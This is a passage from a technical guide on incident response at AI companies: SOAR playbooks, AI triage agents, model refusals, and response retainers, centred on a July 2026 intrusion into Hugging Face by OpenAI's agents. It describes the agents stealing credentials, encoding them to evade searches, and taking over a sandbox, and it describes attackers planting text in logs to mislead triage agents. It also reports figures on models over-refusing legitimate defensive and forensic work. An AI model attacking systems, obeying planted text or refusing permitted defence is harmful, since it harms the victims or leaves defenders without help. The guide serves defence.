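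The policy's narrowness limits its protection. Datadog Security Labs' *Known compromised IAM user access key* warns that under an earlier version, an attacker could still do a wide range of dangerous things if the key's permissions allowed them. It urges customers to deal with the key itself as soon as possible. Since AWS aimed the policy at unauthorised charges, an AI company should not count on it to stop someone reading model weights.

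### Errors in the CoSAI sample playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes six sample playbooks, which cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two attacks on an agent's memory, false tags in a retrieval store and stolen cloud credentials. None covers the theft of model weights, although the framework lists model exfiltration as an example of a playbook a company should have.

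Only the sample on poisoned training data states that it uses CACAO 2.0, and it comes closest to following the standard. Its action steps omit the required agent, which is an easy mistake to make because the first full example in the specification omits it too. The sample also uses the command type "jupyter-nb" where the standard has "jupyter". It defines a threshold for anomalies, but no step refers to it, so someone who raised it from 0.85 to 0.95 to make the playbook less sensitive would change nothing.

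The other five samples have larger faults.

| In the five samples | In CACAO 2.0 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No version field | Compulsory | A tool cannot tell which rules apply |
| Steps of type "decision" | Not on the closed list; the author should use if-condition or switch-condition | The step is invalid |
| "next_step" links the steps | The links are "on_completion", "on_success" and "on_failure" | A tool cannot find the next step |
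| Actions have a description but no commands or agent | Both are compulsory | There is nothing to run |
| Playbook type "incident-response" | Permitted, but not one of the eight | A search for mitigation playbooks misses it |
| The creator is a team's name | The creator must be an identifier | A tool cannot match it to a known author |

All six also use readable identifiers where the standard requires long unique codes. OASIS does the same in some of its published examples, so this is a minor fault, but anyone who reuses the samples has to replace the identifiers.

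A tool that follows the standard should reject the five files. A more lenient tool could do worse by importing a file, ignoring the fields it does not recognise and displaying a playbook that looks in order but whose steps do nothing. Companies can catch most of these errors with Cyentific AS's *CACAO JSON schemas*, which the firm handed over to OASIS in December 2023. These files check only a playbook's structure, so a playbook can pass and still block the wrong machine.

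The samples also have problems with the order of their steps, which rewriting the fields would not fix. All five record the incident last, so a run that fails halfway may leave no record, and none has a branch for a failed step. If the prompt-injection sample traces an attack to an agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline without approval before alerting the SOC. The cloud-credentials sample isolates a machine and revokes its keys without copying anything first, although CoSAI recommends elsewhere in the framework making forensic copies before containment. The samples are useful as lists of things to consider, but a company should write its own playbooks from the specification.

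### When to automate a step

A company should automate a step if the expected cost of waiting for a person is higher than the expected cost of acting wrongly:

p × D > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the chance that the alert is real, D is the harm a delay would cause if it is, and W is the harm the action would cause if it isn't.

People tend to overestimate p, the share of alerts that are real, because they confuse it with the share of attacks that a detector catches. Suppose a system examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are real attacks. The detector flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of everything else. On average, that gives 9.5 real alerts and 99.9 false ones (1% of 9,990). Only 9.5 of 109.4 alerts, or about 9%, are real, even though the detector catches 95% of attacks.

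At that rate, there are 10.5 false alerts for every real one, so a step passes the test only if a delay would cost more than 10.5 times as much as a mistake. The table applies this test to the worked playbook, using invented costs and assuming that a person needs 15 minutes to decide. For the last two actions, it assumes that the playbook has already blocked M.

| Action | Cost of delay if real (D) | Cost of a mistake (W) | p × D | (1 − p) × W | Automate? |
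|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs | $5,000 | $1 | $434 | $1 | Yes |
| Block one machine | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $86,800 | $1,830 | Yes |
| Disable the key | $100,000 | $20,000 | $8,680 | $18,300 | No |
| Take the model offline | $50,000 | $500,000 | $4,340 | $457,000 | No |

Copying logs passes because it costs almost nothing. Blocking a machine passes even though more than nine in ten blocks will be mistakes, because each mistake costs little and is easy to reverse. Disabling the key fails because the block has already stopped most of the harm. If the block fails, a delay again costs $1,000,000 and disabling the key passes easily, which is the reason for the first exception in step 5.

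Enrichment can change the answer by raising p. Suppose the lookups find no owner for M in 80% of real thefts but in only 5% of false alarms. Of the 109.4 alerts, 7.6 real ones and 5 false ones would have no known owner, so p rises to 60% for those alerts. Disabling the key then saves about $60,000 in expected harm, at an expected cost of about $8,000. The company could let the playbook disable the key automatically whenever M has no known owner, and keep the approval for other cases. About a fifth of real thefts would still wait for the analyst.

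Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. Catching all 10 attacks instead of 95% of them would raise p, the share of alerts that are real attacks, only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Keeping the detection rate at 95% but flagging 0.1% of harmless events instead of 1% would raise p to 49%.

One weakness of the rule is that nobody knows how much the theft of a model would cost its owner, particularly if the thief could use it for further attacks. But a rough ratio is enough to apply the rule, and for the least and most disruptive steps, the decision is the same across a wide range of estimates.

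The more serious weakness is that the rule treats alerts one at a time, while false alarms often come in groups. If a network change gave every serving machine a new address, the playbook would treat them all as unknown and cut them off from the weight store, and the service would shrink as machines restarted. An attacker who knew the playbook could try to cause this. The company should therefore limit how many of its own machines the playbook may block in an hour, and page a second person when the playbook reaches that limit. Machines that the company does not own should not count towards the limit, or a thief could use them to exhaust it.

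### The 2025 guidance from Australia, the United States and their partners

On 27 May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate published three guides to SIEM and SOAR. The NSA (2025) lists itself among the co-signatories, along with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, the Czech Republic and Singapore.

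The guide for executives advises organisations to get a SIEM working properly and make sure its alerts are accurate before considering SOAR. The arithmetic above supports this order, since a playbook repeats every error in the alerts that start it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns organisations against buying SOAR too early, including when they have only just installed a SIEM, because misfires can disrupt the service. It also warns executives that automated actions can get in the way of human responders. In the worked example, a playbook that shut M down would erase the memory that an analyst was about to copy.

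An accurate SIEM needs a baseline of ordinary activity, which the Australian Signals Directorate expects will take at least several weeks to build. If an intruder is already inside, the team may record the intruder's behaviour as normal. This could easily have happened at OpenAI, given how long agents had been using its package server. The agencies also note that a failed search often returns no report, which staff can mistake for a sign that nothing is wrong.

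The Australian Signals Directorate lists the specialists needed to write playbooks: security staff to choose the steps, engineers to build them, developers who know how the steps might affect the company's own products, and lawyers or compliance experts. Without enough skill or confidence in automation, an expensive platform may sit unused. For the continuing work, CoSAI makes the SOC accountable for building the steps, IT operations for the credentials, and product managers for the severity and impact scores. Making product managers accountable for the scores is sensible for an AI service because they know which outages would hurt customers most, but they should set the scores together with someone who understands the attacks.

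The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and they give no figures on how often playbooks misfire. Their advice is still awkward for a young AI company, which may have very valuable model weights, a small security team and attackers that work at machine speed.

Such a company can get much of the protection without a SOAR platform by keeping the list of approved machines up to date and having the storage system refuse reads from all others. Engineers then have to register each new machine before it can load a model, which takes them some time every day. The company should still raise an alert for each refused read, because a refusal may mean someone has stolen a key.

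A company that does buy a platform should test it with exercises. The agencies recommend repeating the same well-known attack techniques on a schedule to measure improvement, and occasionally adding new ones. For the worked playbook, a tester could use K to read a dummy checkpoint from an unlisted machine and time how long the block takes.

### Protecting the SOAR platform

An intruder who controls the SOAR platform can use its permissions against the defenders, for example to disable their accounts, unblock a machine, or mark an alert as explained and close it. The platform is also a convenient place to collect credentials because its connectors need them for many other systems.

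Some security teams build playbooks in n8n, a general automation tool that stores credentials by design. According to AIMultiple, CISA confirmed in March 2026 that attackers were exploiting a flaw in n8n, and gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix it. In early February, scans by the Shadowserver Foundation had found more than 24,700 unpatched copies exposed to the internet. Many of these were probably not used for security work, since n8n, as AIMultiple notes, lacks several functions of a true SOAR product. Organisations that host n8n themselves also have to patch it themselves.

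The most useful protection is to give each playbook its own account with as few permissions as possible. The account that blocks M needs permission to add blocks, but not to remove them or read the model's weights. A thief who stole this account could disrupt the service but couldn't copy the model. Analysts can use a separate account to lift blocks.

The playbooks need protection too, since an intruder could add one line that exempts a particular machine. A second person should approve every change, and the platform should run only signed versions. A playbook from outside can have a valid signature and still be forged, because the forger can enclose their own certificate. OASIS therefore tells users to verify that an enclosed certificate comes from the organisation it names. It also warns that playbooks can contain executable code and malicious addresses, so a company should open them in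 an isolated environment first.

Isolating the SOAR platform itself is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests keeping the SIEM and its logs in a separate part of the network that accepts only log traffic, but notes that a SOAR platform placed there may not be able to perform some of its actions. One compromise is to let the platform open connections to the few systems it acts on and accept incoming connections only from the SIEM and a few administrators' machines.

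Responders also need a way to work without the automation platform. They should keep a copy of each playbook, and an emergency account for the weight store, somewhere the platform cannot reach. If they suspect an intruder controls the platform, they can disconnect it and carry out the steps by hand.

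## Using AI agents to triage alerts and analyse evidence

A playbook lists every lookup in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses each one after reading the result of the last. The agent can therefore investigate alerts for which nobody has written a playbook, but it can also stop too early or follow the wrong lead.

### How an agent investigates an alert

The agent starts with the alert and a set of tools, such as one that searches the SIEM by account, address or time. It proposes explanations and looks for records that would fit one but not another. It repeats this until it closes the alert, passes it to an analyst or, if it has permission, acts.

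In the last section's example playbook, an unlisted machine uses a key to read model weights. The playbook looks up owners and planned changes, then follows fixed branches. An agent could also check which account created the machine and what else that account did that night. The evidence would suggest an innocent explanation if the account had created forty identical machines and the engineers' deployment log had a matching entry, but it would suggest theft if the account had created only that machine, minutes after a login from an unfamiliar address.

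Some systems divide this work among several agents. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent picks the line of investigation, others collect evidence, and another weighs it and decides. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent whose job is to object. In one of its examples, a mail account had logged in seven times in three minutes. The first agent concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that this was an attack. The second agent, which saw the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third agent agreed with the second and correctly closed the alert as harmless.

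An agent that decides to block a machine still needs software to apply the block, record it and undo it if necessary. A cautious design uses the agent only for a playbook's lookups. The agent's findings inform the decision, but the playbook's limits and approval steps still apply.

### The dispute over SOAR's future

Gartner, a firm that sells advice on which technology to buy, publishes "hype cycle" reports that place products on a curve from early excitement through disappointment to a plateau of ordinary use. In 2024 it marked SOAR "obsolete before plateau" and lowered its rating of SOAR's benefit from high to moderate. *Is SOAR Obsolete?* (2024), from the SOAR vendor D3 Security, argued that the criticisms applied to one kind of SOAR and that the solution was a better SOAR product.

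D3 rewrote the article in July 2026. The company now considers hand-written playbooks obsolete, because teams wrote them for a few dozen kinds of incident and then spent their time maintaining them. It still considers the software that carries out the actions essential. D3 now sells Morpheus, an AI product that it markets as a replacement for SOAR, so each version of the article favoured what the company was selling at the time. The table gives D3's account of its competitors.

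| Product | What became of it by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cortex XSOAR (Palo Alto Networks) | The company named a successor, Cortex AgentiX, in October 2025 |
| Siemplify (Google) | Google absorbed it into its Google SecOps platform |
| QRadar SOAR (IBM) | IBM sold its QRadar cloud assets to Palo Alto in 2024, and customers' migration paths lead to Cortex |
| Splunk SOAR (Cisco) | Cisco is adding agent features gradually |
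| Swimlane | The company now presents it as general automation with AI on top |
| FortiSOAR (Fortinet) | It continues as part of Fortinet's own suite |

The table supports D3's view that SOAR is disappearing as a separate product, but not D3's statement that nobody buys pre-written playbooks any more. FortiSOAR is still on sale, and Morpheus itself lets customers build fixed playbooks.

Gartner is also wary of the AI agents that are supposed to take over. According to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, which summarises the edition of 5 June 2026, Gartner places AI SOC agents at the "peak of inflated expectations", calls the technology embryonic and estimates its market penetration at 1% to 5%. It repeatedly warns about vendors that relabel ordinary features as AI agents, and advises buyers to run a rigorous pilot and pay no premium until they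 have measured results. Dropzone sells SOC agents and Gartner names it as a sample vendor, so it had little reason to exaggerate these warnings.

AI assistants built into existing security products are much more common, with adoption at 20% to 50%. Gartner says users are becoming disillusioned with them because each one usually works only within its own product. Most companies therefore still rely on people and fixed rules to decide what to do about an alert.

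### What controlled tests have found

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs, which included a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. Each AI system tested received one alert at a time and had to search for the rest of the evidence itself. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. Every AI system used GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

| Method | How it investigates | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
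|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Decides, answers its own checking questions, then revises | 70.2% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | Uses separate agents to propose, challenge and judge | 3.1% | 33,942 |

Two other common methods fell between Direct-Prompt and Chain-of-Verification. One, ReAct, uses each result to choose the next search. It wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. The Australian guidance warns that human analysts make the same mistake.

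Asking an agent to review its own answer reduced accuracy. The review stage in Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

AIDA, the design by Tsegai and colleagues, is allowed to close an alert only if it has positive evidence of an innocent cause or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed seven attack alerts and passed 12 harmless ones to analysts. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds to process. The thief in the last section's example could copy about 16 gigabytes, or 3% of the model, in that time, so the automatic block should not wait for the agent.

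The detector in the last section produced 109.4 alerts, of which 9.5, or about 9%, were real. If AIDA checked them all with these error rates, about 10.4 would remain, and 89% of those would be real. A playbook could then disable the stolen key without human approval.

It would be rash to count on that, because two kinds of noisy web scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed all three alerts from a quieter kind of scan and one of the two in which an intruder gained higher privileges. These are too few alerts to estimate a detection rate, but a thief using a valid key would resemble the quiet cases more than the noisy ones. AIDA also did well on a second recording, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts and raising two false alarms, but that recording came from the same family of datasets.

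A simpler design might do almost as well. On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA's first agent working alone and the full system each missed 4 of the 54 attack alerts. The single agent raised five false alarms, compared with one for the full system, but used less than a fifth as many tokens. A small security team could reasonably start with the single agent.

Models newer than GPT-4.1 may do better. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 alerts and on 25 forensic investigations with 229 questions. Recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet clearly beat earlier ones, especially on the more complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. The models received the relevant files with each task, so the results do not show how well they would find the evidence themselves.

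Few studies directly compare AI agents with fixed rules. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an agent found every attack in a set of alerts while fixed rules found 75%, and that the agent cut simulated handling time from 7.5 to 6 minutes. The set contained six invented alerts, so the difference in detection was one alert.

The speed figures for working SOCs come from vendors. D3, for example, advertises that Morpheus triages up to 95% of alerts in under two minutes, but gives no error rate or test design. A buyer needs both to judge whether the triage is accurate, because a system could be fast by closing alerts without examining them.

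### How Hugging Face used models in July 2026

Hugging Face used language models both to detect the July intrusion and to reconstruct it. Its detection system uses models to separate real signals from daily noise in security records, and connections between several of these signals exposed the attack. The company has not said which model it used for detection. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, credits GLM-5.2, but Hugging Face mentions that model only when describing the later analysis.

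For that analysis, the company ran agents over the full log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise (traces that show an attacker was present), listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, but the estimate is plausible, since one analyst spending a minute on each event would need about 283 hours.

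The log was also unusually confusing because most of the recorded actions had failed, and the few that worked were scattered among them. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, adds in an article for the training organisation SANS that the attacking agents left behind long monologues and test code that looked like rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence).

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The work required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models in its disclosure, but according to Fortune they were Anthropic's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

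Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, states that the switch to an open-weight model delayed the response, but Hugging Face does not mention a delay in its disclosure. Bianco works at Cisco Talos, which sells incident response, but makes the fair point that most organisations could not set up an open-weight model in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face hosts such models as part of its business.

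### Refusals and trusted-access schemes

The episode quickly led to a broader argument about safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited it as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. The company was more restrained in its own disclosure, saying that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

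According to The Stack, when Anthropic re-released two models on 30 June, it acknowledged that it had deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. A filter that receives only the text of an exploit has little basis for distinguishing a sender who is investigating an attack from one who is preparing one.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, counting vague answers as refusals.

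| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts that stated the student's authority to do the work were refused more often (21.8%) than prompts that didn't (11.6%). Part of the reason could be that students mentioned their authority when asking for riskier things. But when the researchers removed those statements from the same prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

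The result of zero for log analysis would have misled Hugging Face, whose logs were full of working attack code. A company should therefore test a model on logs from a real attack.

Providers' main answer is to check defenders' identities and relax safeguards for those they approve. OpenAI had such a scheme before the July attack. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold (2026) reported in April that the scheme, which began with selected companies and researchers, was opening to vetted government bodies at every level. The current version includes an approval-only tier, Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals for malware analysis and incident response. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its Astra model even in this tier. It also tells customers not to enable the scheme for third parties, so an outside response firm would probably need its own approval.

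Anthropic expanded its scheme in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The Defense Access tier covers incident investigation and malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Applications for Red Team Access, which adds authorised attacks on one's own systems, can take a few weeks. The July intrusion lasted about four days, so a company that applied after discovering an attack could easily get its answer too late. Ordinary users can still use the generally available models to triage alerts.

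Approval for special access may not remove every block. Anthropic ran 50 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted multi-stage cyber operations. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and under Red Team Access they blocked none. Defense Access does not cover attacks, so its blocks were intentional, and the trials do not measure how often the filters stop forensic work. Practitioners quoted in InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) complain that even after verification, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

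### Planted text, confident errors and leaked evidence

Attackers write part of the evidence that an agent reads. Logs record file names, account names and web addresses word for word, so an intruder can use one to tell the agent that the activity is an approved test. Tsegai and colleagues warn that attackers may influence the evidence, but they don't report testing this. AIDA's low miss rate may therefore not hold against an intruder who expects an AI analyst.

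The best protection against planted text is a rule that the agent never accepts text from the affected systems as proof that activity is harmless. If a log entry mentions an approved test, the agent should have to find the approval in a register that the intruder could not edit. The agent should also have read-only access. A planted sentence could still make it close a real alert, but the agent could not unblock a machine or delete a log.

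Agents can also be very confident and wrong, as in the mail account example. Agreement between agents is not a reliable safeguard. In the second recording, all three of AIDA's agents agreed to close an alert about a real attack after a search found only the alert itself.

Analysts should therefore check some of the closed alerts, though a small sample will find few missed attacks. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, including the seven attacks it missed. A random sample of 100 would have had only about an even chance of including any of those seven. Staging harmless test attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes gives a useful estimate of how often it misses attacks, and does so much sooner.

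Using a hosted model also means sending evidence outside the company, often including working passwords and customers' data. Anthropic's scheme requires data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse, but exempts some organisations already approved for zero retention. Buying the agent from a security firm can add another recipient. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Proofpoint and SentinelOne among the firms that use OpenAI's models in their investigation services, so a customer should ask whether its logs go to both the security firm and OpenAI. Responders should cancel exposed credentials or remove them from the files before uploading.

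### Checklist for having a vetted model ready

1. Collect test material. Use logs from past incidents and exercises, including real attack code, and have an analyst write down the correct findings.
2. Test several models on it. Size is a poor guide: in AIDA, the open-weight Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of attack alerts.
3. Record refusals separately from mistakes, for each kind of task. Repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or its filters. Bianco recommends tracking refusal rates for this purpose.
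4. Apply for trusted access now. Check which models and tasks it covers, how long the provider keeps the data, and whether an outside response team may use it.
5. Keep an open-weight model as well, even with trusted access. As Lee puts it, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Store a copy of the weights and their hash.
6. Reserve separate machines for it. An AI company may plan to use its ordinary serving machines, but an intruder could be on them. The reserved machines should have no route to the internet.
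7. Check the capacity. If 17,000 events average 1,000 tokens each, one pass means reading 17 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens a second that takes just under an hour, and an investigation needs many passes.
8. Require a reference to a log entry for every finding, and name the analyst who will check the important ones before anyone acts on them.
9. Practise the switch. Have the hosted model "refuse" halfway through an exercise, and time how long the team takes to continue on its own machines.

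## Hiring an outside response team before it is needed

A large break-in can occupy a dozen investigators for weeks, and few companies employ that many. A retainer gives a company access to outside investigators at short notice, but they will know nothing about its systems unless they and the company have prepared together.

### What a retainer buys

Many contracts set two response times. A specialist must start helping remotely within a few hours, and someone must set off for the site within about a day. Both times normally run from the customer's call, so any hours in which nobody noticed the alert add to the total delay. The customer should also check what counts as a response, because a loosely worded clause can be met by a call back from a duty manager who has no access to any systems. A firm that misses the deadline may owe only a credit towards later work.

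Most retainers also include a block of hours. Firms rarely publish their contracts, but a lawsuit revealed that in January 2019 the American bank Capital One agreed a statement of work with the security firm Mandiant for 285 hours. Six investigators working 12 hours a day would use that up in four days. Since such a block covers only the start of a large case, the contract should also fix the price of further hours and the number of people the firm must supply.

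Response teams spend much of their time on forensics, which means copying disks, memory and logs without altering them and using the copies to work out what the intruder did. Firms also offer crisis management, in which they run the calls, record who decided what and brief the directors. Many let customers use leftover hours for exercises, playbook reviews or searches for undetected intruders. An AI company should hold an exercise in the first months of the contract so that the investigators learn where its checkpoints and logs are before an incident.

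### Prepaid, zero-cost and insurer-appointed retainers

| Form | Cost in advance | What the company usually gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid | A block of hours each year | A guaranteed response time and a lower hourly rate | Unused hours may expire |
| Zero-cost | Nothing | Agreed rates and legal terms, often with no guaranteed response time | Prepaid customers come first when many call at once |
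| Insurer-appointed | Part of the insurance premium | A firm from the insurer's list, which the insurer pays once costs pass the deductible | The firm may never have seen the company's systems |

Firms usually quote prices privately, so these figures are invented. Suppose a prepaid contract costs $80,000 a year for 200 hours, with further hours at the same $400 rate, while a zero-cost contract charges $600 an hour. In a year with a 300-hour incident, the prepaid customer pays $120,000 and the other pays $180,000, a difference of $60,000. In a quiet year, the prepaid customer spends the $80,000 on exercises. If those exercises are worth only $40,000 to the company, the prepaid contract breaks even at a 40% chance of a serious incident each year, which is high. A company that would have bought the exercises anyway loses nothing in a quiet year. For other companies, the main reason to prepay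 is the guaranteed response time.

Insurance can conflict with either kind of contract, because an insurer may refuse to pay a firm it did not approve. A company that has trained its own outside team should get the insurer's written consent to use it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists cyber insurance among the exposures that autonomous agents create, so a company that tests agents should also ask whether its policy covers damage they do to others.

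### Public help

Government help is free, but a company cannot rely on getting much of it. In the United States, CISA can assist operators of critical infrastructure on request. The FBI investigates the crime, but the victim must repair its own systems. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, adds that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still listed the timing of that contact as unknown in late July, and the FBI declined to comment. The FBI's contribution to the response is not public.

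Several governments publish lists of assessed response firms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assesses firms at two levels, the higher one for attacks on networks of national importance. The French and German cyber agencies, ANSSI and BSI, also keep lists. These lists are a good way to exclude incompetent firms, but the assessors check general forensic skill, so a listed firm may never have worked on a training cluster.

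The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is in effect a retainer held by governments. The EU created it through the Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025. ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, received €36 million over three years to run it. The agency signs contracts with private response firms in advance, and member states can use leftover capacity for preparation. Divided evenly among 27 countries, the funding is about €440,000 a year each, enough for a few large cases at most.

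National authorities and EU bodies, not companies, request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. They can do so for organisations in critical sectors that suffer a significant or large-scale incident. Those sectors include cloud and data-centre providers but not model developers as such. A company that only trains models may therefore not qualify, and should ask its national authority now whether it does.

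### What to settle before an attack

An AI company should agree the following with its outside team when it signs the contract.

1. Decide who may see weights and prompts. Investigators can often trace a stolen checkpoint from its hash and the storage logs without opening the file. However, Cisco, whose Talos division sells incident response, advises saving a snapshot of the production weights at once, because a regulator may ask what the model "knew" at the time. It also advises saving query logs, records of the training data and the model's configuration. The snapshot can stay in the company's storage, and the team can run any tests on company machines. A named employee should approve each batch of stored prompts that the team reads.
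2. Create accounts and set aside clean machines. The accounts should stay disabled until the incident commander needs them, and the machines should not join the company's ordinary network. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT firm's summary of Hugging Face's own account, the agents entered the company's private network with a stolen key and reached 181 devices through it. An investigator's laptop on that network could have been one of them.
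3. Give the team read-only access to the logs, and test it. In Cisco's view, a company with thorough logs can complete an investigation in days, while one without them may never complete it.
4. Arrange a way to talk outside the affected network. At 21:06 UTC on 11 July, the agents confirmed that they had a working user token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, according to OpenAI. Neither company has reported that they read the responders' messages, but a human intruder would certainly have tried. A separate messaging service and a printed list of phone numbers cost very little.
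5. Decide who may collect evidence from other people's machines. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox that they had taken over, according to the company's timeline as quoted by Schneier on Security. Its reconstruction of the attack depends on those logs. Access without the owner's permission may be illegal, so a lawyer should set the rules in advance.

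Conflicts of interest are harder to settle. If the same firm works for the company an attack came from and the company it hit, it has a reason to go easy on one of them, and it holds confidential information about both. A firm normally checks for conflicts by comparing a new client's opponents with its client list. That check would have found nothing on 16 July, when Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. The contract should therefore cover conflicts that emerge during a case. It could require the firm to disclose the conflict within a day, separate the two teams and, if the client wishes, hand the evidence to a second firm named in the contract.

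The investigators' software can create the same conflict. If Hugging Face's outside specialists had used OpenAI's models to read the logs, they would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme and offered help using its models for defence. That help is useful for finding weaknesses, but a victim should use another supplier's model to analyse the attacker's conduct.

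The company also needs proof that the team understands training clusters and model stores. A list of past clients proves little, so the company should test the team on a small copy of its environment. The team should work out which account copied a dummy checkpoint, whether a loaded model matches its approved hash, and which jobs it can stop without ruining a training run. The test logs should include disguised data, because a plain search can miss it. In Hugging Face's case, according to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that investigators recovered once they had reproduced the agents' encoding.

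### A 4-hour and a 24-hour clause in July 2026

In OpenAI's table of events, Hugging Face's production credentials first leaked at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the agents downloaded its source code about 44 hours later, at 00:50 on Monday 13 July. A clause guaranteeing a response within 4 hours would have started running only when Hugging Face noticed the attack and called, so it would have guaranteed a response before the download only if the call came at least 4 hours earlier.

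Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, which puts detection on Saturday. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests Monday. Both could be true if software flagged the activity on Saturday and people recognised it as an attack only later. That would fit with the alert not immediately paging anyone.

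The table shows three possible times for the call, all in UTC, assuming the outside team takes all the time its contract allows.

| Hugging Face calls | Help starts under a 4-hour clause | Help starts under a 24-hour clause |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 14:14 | Saturday 18:14, 30 hours 36 minutes before the source-code download | Sunday 14:14, 10 hours 36 minutes before |
| Sunday 00:00 | Sunday 04:00, 20 hours 50 minutes before | Monday 00:00, 50 minutes before |
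| Monday 00:00 | Monday 04:00, 3 hours 10 minutes after | Tuesday 00:00, 23 hours 10 minutes after |

If Hugging Face had called the outside team on Saturday afternoon, the faster clause could have made a large difference. By 18:14 the agents were already running commands on Hugging Face's machines and had taken cloud credentials. They did not find the key to its code repositories until 19:32 or the key to its private network until 20:18, and according to noze, they used one stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters at 22:43. The outside team would have had 78 minutes to prevent the first of these three steps. If it had then needed six hours to get accounts and logs, it would have started work after all three.

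A 24-hour team would also have arrived after those three events. It could still have cancelled the stolen keys before the agents used them to download the source code. It would have started work two hours before the agents collected more credentials, including some for production databases.

If the company had called at midnight on Sunday night, neither a 24-hour nor a 4-hour clause would have saved the source code. Calling on Saturday afternoon would have gained almost 34 hours, compared with 20 from upgrading to the 4-hour clause. A company that can afford only one improvement should make sure serious alerts wake somebody up.

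A retainer could not have prevented the first loss, because the agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials to their shared message board by 05:04 on Saturday, 26 minutes after the leak. The thief in the earlier playbook example would also finish long before an outside team called back.

The comparison also favours outside teams by assuming they would have acted sooner than Hugging Face's own staff. According to noze, the agents' activity ended after the company's security team cut network access, a step that needs authority more than outside expertise. The post-mortem that Lee describes for SANS recommends authorising someone in advance to shut agents down. If a company likewise authorised its on-duty staff to cut network access, they could act while they wait for the outside team.

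### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Two rules let a company withhold some of them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and courts sometimes extend it to experts the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A company may be able to withhold an investigator's report, but it must still answer a proper question about which machine the intruder entered.

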